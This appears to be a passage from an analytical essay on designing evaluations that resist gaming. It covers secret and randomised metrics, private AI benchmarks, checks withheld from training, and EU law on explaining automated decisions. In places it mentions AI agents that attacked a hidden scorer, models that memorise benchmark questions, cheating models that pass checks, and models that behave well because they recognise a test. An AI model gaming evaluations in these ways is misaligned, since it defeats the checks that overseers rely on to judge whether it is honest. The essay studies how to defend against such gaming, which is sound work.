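The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on guesses about a scorer even though it was hidden from them. Besides hiding a fixed test, evaluators can, for example, change what they measure, choose it at random, or leave some results out of the decisions that shape the people or systems they judge.

### Secret metrics and how long they last

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) compares ways to design performance measures for companies and public bodies. One is to keep the metric secret. People who understand the goal but not the metric will work on whatever they think the evaluator is likely to reward, and will find it hard to exploit its details. If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards seem arbitrary and motivate nobody.

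To keep criteria secret, the evaluator must also collect the data unnoticed. A shop chain can time its queues from till records without telling the staff, but people who sit a test can see roughly what it covers.

People scored on a secret metric can still work out what it rewards as results come in. Insiders may also leak the metric on purpose, because the managers who run a scheme often look good when its scores rise. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best if the evaluator uses them once and then changes them, as examiners do when they write new questions each year. New questions make last year's answers useless, but candidates who know which types of question usually come up still have an unfair advantage.

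### Settling the criteria after the work is done

An evaluator can also publish several measures and pick at random which one will count. Suppose a chain pays a shop manager £10 for a good score on a single published measure. A trick that raises only this measure costs the manager £3. Running the shop better also raises it but costs £8, so the manager uses the trick.

Now suppose the chain has four measures, each with its own £3 trick, and picks one at random at the end of the year to decide whether to pay the £10. A single trick brings in £2.50 on average, which is less than it costs, and all four cost £12, which is more than the £10 they would earn. It still costs £8 to run the shop better, and doing so raises every measure, so it earns the £10 whichever one the chain picks.

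A manager who is indifferent to risk would behave the same way if the chain openly paid £2.50 for each of the four measures, so with such a manager the draw only saves the chain from taking the other three measurements. Ederer and colleagues proved that random weights can do more with people who dislike risk. Neither method helps if one trick raises all four measures. Manheim gives the example of a school system that tests more subjects to measure learning more broadly, which achieves nothing if pupils cheat in the tests.

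Drawing measures at random for each evaluation makes past scores useless for predicting the next one, but people can still neglect anything that is not on the list of possible measures. Random weights also rarely match the true importance of each measure, and people may consider random selection unfair. But a chain that randomly assigns different measures to its shops can later compare the shops to find out which measure worked best.

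The evaluator can also choose the weights after seeing the results. Nobody can leak weights that do not exist yet, and the evaluator can discard a measure that shows signs of gaming. In the shop example with a single measure, the £3 trick stops being worthwhile if the manager thinks there is more than a 70 per cent chance that the chain will notice it and discard the measure.

The evaluator may choose weights that justify a decision it has already made. Manheim suggests announcing the procedure in advance, limiting it to part of the metric, and letting someone who is not directly involved choose the weights. The evaluator could also commit in advance to drawing the weights at random at the end, which removes the opportunity for favouritism. Either way, people find out late what the evaluator rewarded, which can make the reward less effective.

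### Adding measures and limiting rewards

Some designs reduce gaming by measuring more of the goal rather than by hiding the criteria. If a school's score depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Adding even a crude measure, such as the time spent in art classes, gives the school a reason to keep those classes. Broader measurement also reduces the harm from leakage, because people who learn the formula still have to attend to more of the goal. But each new measure can be gamed, and more testing leaves less time for teaching.

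Manheim recommends a "pre-mortem", in which designers imagine how people might game a measure before introducing it. They should not respond by prescribing every step. Measuring teachers by classroom hours may discourage them from planning lessons, but requiring fixed amounts of planning and every other useful activity would stop them from choosing what works best for their pupils.

An evaluator can also stop increasing the reward once a score reaches a target. Leaked information is then worth less, because it can't earn anyone more than the reward for reaching the target. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target also have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who are paid for every extra sale. But people may stop making an effort once they reach the target. A limit can also become a target. Manheim describes how airlines responded to a cap on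 flight crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to it as possible, so some may now work longer than before.

Human judgment can catch what a formula misses, such as a programmer who writes code quickly but badly, but peer reviews take up working time and reward people who flatter their colleagues. Sometimes not measuring at all is better. Manheim cites research on civil services in which giving officials autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely.

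### Keeping the questions private and the design public

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that AI evaluators keep a test's content private and publish its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. To illustrate the risk of public questions, they cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

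They compare five existing tests:

- The SAT, an American university admissions test, comes close to their ideal. The College Board keeps current questions confidential, but it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different demographic groups.
- The face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use images that companies never see, often even after the test is over. NIST publishes detailed results and analyses of errors, including demographic bias, and has no commercial interest in who wins.
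- SEAL, a set of leaderboards run by the company Scale AI, keeps its questions private and describes its methods in general terms. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, and if that data resembles its tests, its customers have an advantage.
- Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its visitors all the time, but its scoring rule is public and fixed. Truong and colleagues consider this rule part of the content and argue that publishing it encourages developers to optimise for the Arena.
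- HELM, from Stanford University, publishes almost everything, including the questions, the models' answers and the scoring code. This lets anyone check the results, but also lets developers train on the test. Its medical version withholds some items to protect patients' privacy.

Private questions protect against memorisation, but for less time with AI models than with people. A student remembers only part of an exam, whereas the developer of a commercial model can usually store the full text of every question because the questions pass through its servers. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to replace questions regularly, generate new ones or limit how often each model is tested on them. SEAL excludes models whose developers may already have seen its questions. NIST has less of this problem because companies submit their algorithms to it for testing.

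Developers can still learn from a public design what types of task to train for. If it lists the 40 out of 100 tasks that an evaluator can test, the developer cannot memorise the questions but can safely ignore the other 60. Publishing the design therefore gives up the advantage of the hidden draw in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), which relied on developers believing that any task might come up. In return, customers can see that the test leaves out 60 tasks and give the score less weight.

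The harm this does depends on how well the published description matches the goal. A student who studies algebra because the SAT covers it gets better at algebra, but a developer who learns that the Arena's score depends on visitors' votes may train its model just to please visitors.

Truong and colleagues count the rules for scoring answers as private content, which is inconsistent with their request elsewhere that evaluators publish their scoring criteria. Whether these rules are public matters when a test contains mistakes. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working fixes because of details such as a function's name, and a general description of the benchmark would not have revealed this. Evaluators who keep their questions private therefore need independent auditors who can see them.

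The paper also describes two opposing views. Supporters of full openness would publish everything and deal with memorisation by constantly adding new tests. Supporters of full secrecy think that models can memorise so much that accurate scores matter more than letting others reproduce them. The five cases show how existing tests combine secrecy and openness, but the paper does not measure whether any combination reduces gaming.

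### Checks that stay out of training

An evaluator can also run a check and keep its results out of training. The grader's scores still change the model's parameters, but training cannot favour a behaviour for passing the withheld check.

A check that does not determine approval can remain informative even if it is not secret. Volkswagen's engineers had much less reason to prepare for researchers' road measurements than for the laboratory tests on which approval depended.

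The design assumes that training does not teach the model to pass the check in some other way. If the grader rewards the same outward signs of honesty that the check measures, a model may learn to display them both in training and during the check. A model may also behave well because it recognises the check as a test.

A withheld check becomes less useful when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a training method produces a cheating model nine times out of ten, and the check catches 80 per cent of cheating models and passes all honest ones. A developer who abandons the method after one failed check will release a cheating model 18 per cent of the time. A developer who retrains with the same method until a model passes will release a cheating model 64 per cent of the time, because about 18 cheating models pass for every 10 honest ones. The check is equally accurate in both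 cases, but the second developer ignores the evidence from each failure that the method tends to produce cheating models.

Using a check to choose between a few models leaks less information about the check than training on it does. Picking one of eight models reveals at most three bits. If a developer trained on the check, cheating models might learn to pass it almost every time, so a pass would be almost no evidence of honesty.

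Checks can also become targets when other people start to rely on them. Manheim describes a phonics test that helped find British schoolchildren at risk of reading problems. Officials soon began using it to judge teachers and schools. Psychiatric diagnoses can lose accuracy in a similar way. If an American insurer pays for counselling for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety, clinicians have a reason to diagnose panic disorder in patients who could not otherwise afford treatment.

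The drawback of withholding a check is that the developer cannot use it to train away a fault directly and has to investigate the cause instead. Manheim compares such measures to a noise from a car engine, which may not identify the problem but is very useful as a warning. A manager could similarly use performance figures to decide who needs a mentor rather than who gets a bonus.

### The case against secrecy

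Secrecy also affects people who are not trying to game the evaluation. A student who does not know what an exam covers may study the wrong subject, and a bank may give up a sound investment for fear of doing badly in a stress test. Secrecy also makes it easier for evaluators to hide careless work or conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private benchmark and also sells services to AI developers could shape the test to favour its clients.

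People also find it difficult to contest a mistake if they cannot see how the evaluator reached its decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that indicated very good credit. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

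An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. The woman went back to court, where an expert said she needed the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check the answer against. Without this information, she might not be able to tell a false explanation from a true one.

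### What EU law allows evaluators to hide

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and challenge the result. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough. The court did not require the agency to give her the formula, and held that a complex formula would not be a sufficiently clear explanation.

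If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person affected may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A company can still keep its formula from the public.

This compromise still allows some gaming. Suppose a lender scores applicants on a weighted sum of six features and tells each rejected applicant exactly how much one feature would have had to change for approval. Each answer reveals one point at which the decision flips. Six applicants with different enough feature values could combine these answers to work out the relative weights and the cutoff.

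Gaming was probably a minor risk in the Austrian case, because the expert's examples of the data behind the score were date of birth, address and sex, and people cannot easily change most of these. The bigger risk to the agency was that competitors would copy its method. The ruling also covers only fully automated decisions that seriously affect individuals, so an AI developer could not use it to demand the questions in a private benchmark.

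The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) uses a different compromise for search engines and online marketplaces. It requires them to describe the main factors that determine how they rank websites or sellers, and to explain why some matter more than others. They must also say whether businesses can pay for a better position. The description should help businesses improve their products or how they present them.

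Companies do not have to publish their algorithms or any information that would, "with reasonable certainty", allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. On this wording, a vague fear of gaming is not enough. The regulation's preamble adds that a company's commercial interests can never justify refusing to disclose the main factors.

These rules let a hotel learn that a booking site values recent reviews, but not how many points each review earns. Honest hotels can then work on getting more recent reviews, but dishonest ones also learn that fake reviews are worth buying. Hiding the exact weights makes it harder to calculate how many to buy, though a hotel can still experiment.

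There is little evidence of how well this compromise works. According to *P2B Regulation has teeth*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati, the regulation lay dormant for most of its first six years. Then an Italian regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and Booking amended its own in January 2026 after a French regulator intervened.

The EU may also repeal the regulation. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal among the European Commission's plans to simplify digital law. Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) objects that the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, relies on the regulation's definitions. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) still described the Digital Omnibus as a proposal in November 2026.

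The same package would change the data protection rules behind the credit-scoring judgment. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that companies could then justify automated decisions more easily by designing services that depend on such decisions. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns on these issues.

### A better measure that can be published

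An evaluator has less need for secrecy if the cheapest way to raise the score is to do what the evaluator wants. The manager in the shop example chose a trick that cost £3 over a real improvement that cost £8. If the chain found a measure that cost £9 to fake, it could publish the measure and the manager would run the shop better.

Finding such a measure requires knowing what causes good results. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so starts giving marks for asking questions. Pupils may then ask pointless questions that disrupt the lesson. Similarly, universities that select students by their school grades may favour those who took easy courses. Counting advanced courses as well could help, but counting attendance at study groups could backfire if most of the pupils who attend have poor grades and little interest in the subject.

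The robust rule in the Kenyan phone experiment is the best evidence that an evaluator can improve a measure in this way. But to build it, Björkegren and colleagues first had to pay people to change their behaviour, which many evaluators cannot do.

A better measure cannot always replace secrecy. An inspector who can check only three of ten aisles still has to hide which three, but could publish a clear standard of cleanliness for all ten.

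The table compares these designs with three that earlier sections describe: limited feedback, new tasks and undisclosed vehicle tests.

| Design | Main assumption | Strongest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret metric, changed after use | People understand the goal but cannot guess the metric | Hidden rules in Kenya were more accurate than published ones over challenges of less than a week | People cannot prepare or contest errors |
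| Random draw of measures or checks | The draw covers the whole goal, and no single trick works on everything | Proofs, and Belgian traffic data that support a theory of random police crackdowns | Seems unfair; random weights may not match what matters |
| Criteria chosen afterwards | The evaluator is impartial and can spot gaming | A model by Ederer and colleagues in which choosing late improves balance | Delay and room for favouritism |
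| More measures | Different measures need different tricks | Broader visible tests cut the gap in SpecBench's database task from 35 to 9 points, but did not help on every task | More testing and complexity |
| A target in place of a maximum | The target is high enough | Examples in Manheim | People may stop at the target |
| Limited feedback, as in the Ladder | Participants cannot use many accounts | Proof and simulated attacks | Participants do not see small improvements |
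| New tasks added regularly | The evaluator can find what it has missed | Simulation in *Strategic Evaluation* | Continual work |
| Undisclosed vehicle tests | Software cannot recognise the new tests | US regulators accused Volkswagen of using a second device within six weeks of announcing such tests | Manufacturers cannot prepare for the exact test |
| Private content, public design | The published design covers the goal | Public and private scores stayed close in almost all the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied most closely | Developers can ignore untested tasks; outsiders cannot check the questions |
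| Check kept out of training | Nobody repeatedly selects models by it | Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cars | The developer gives up a training signal |
| Explanation without the formula | The explanation does not reveal enough to game | No direct test of its effect on gaming | Courts or regulators must settle disputes |
| Better published measure | The evaluator knows what is hard to fake | The robust rule in Kenya reduced the loss from disclosure by 59 per cent | Expensive research, and some loss of information |
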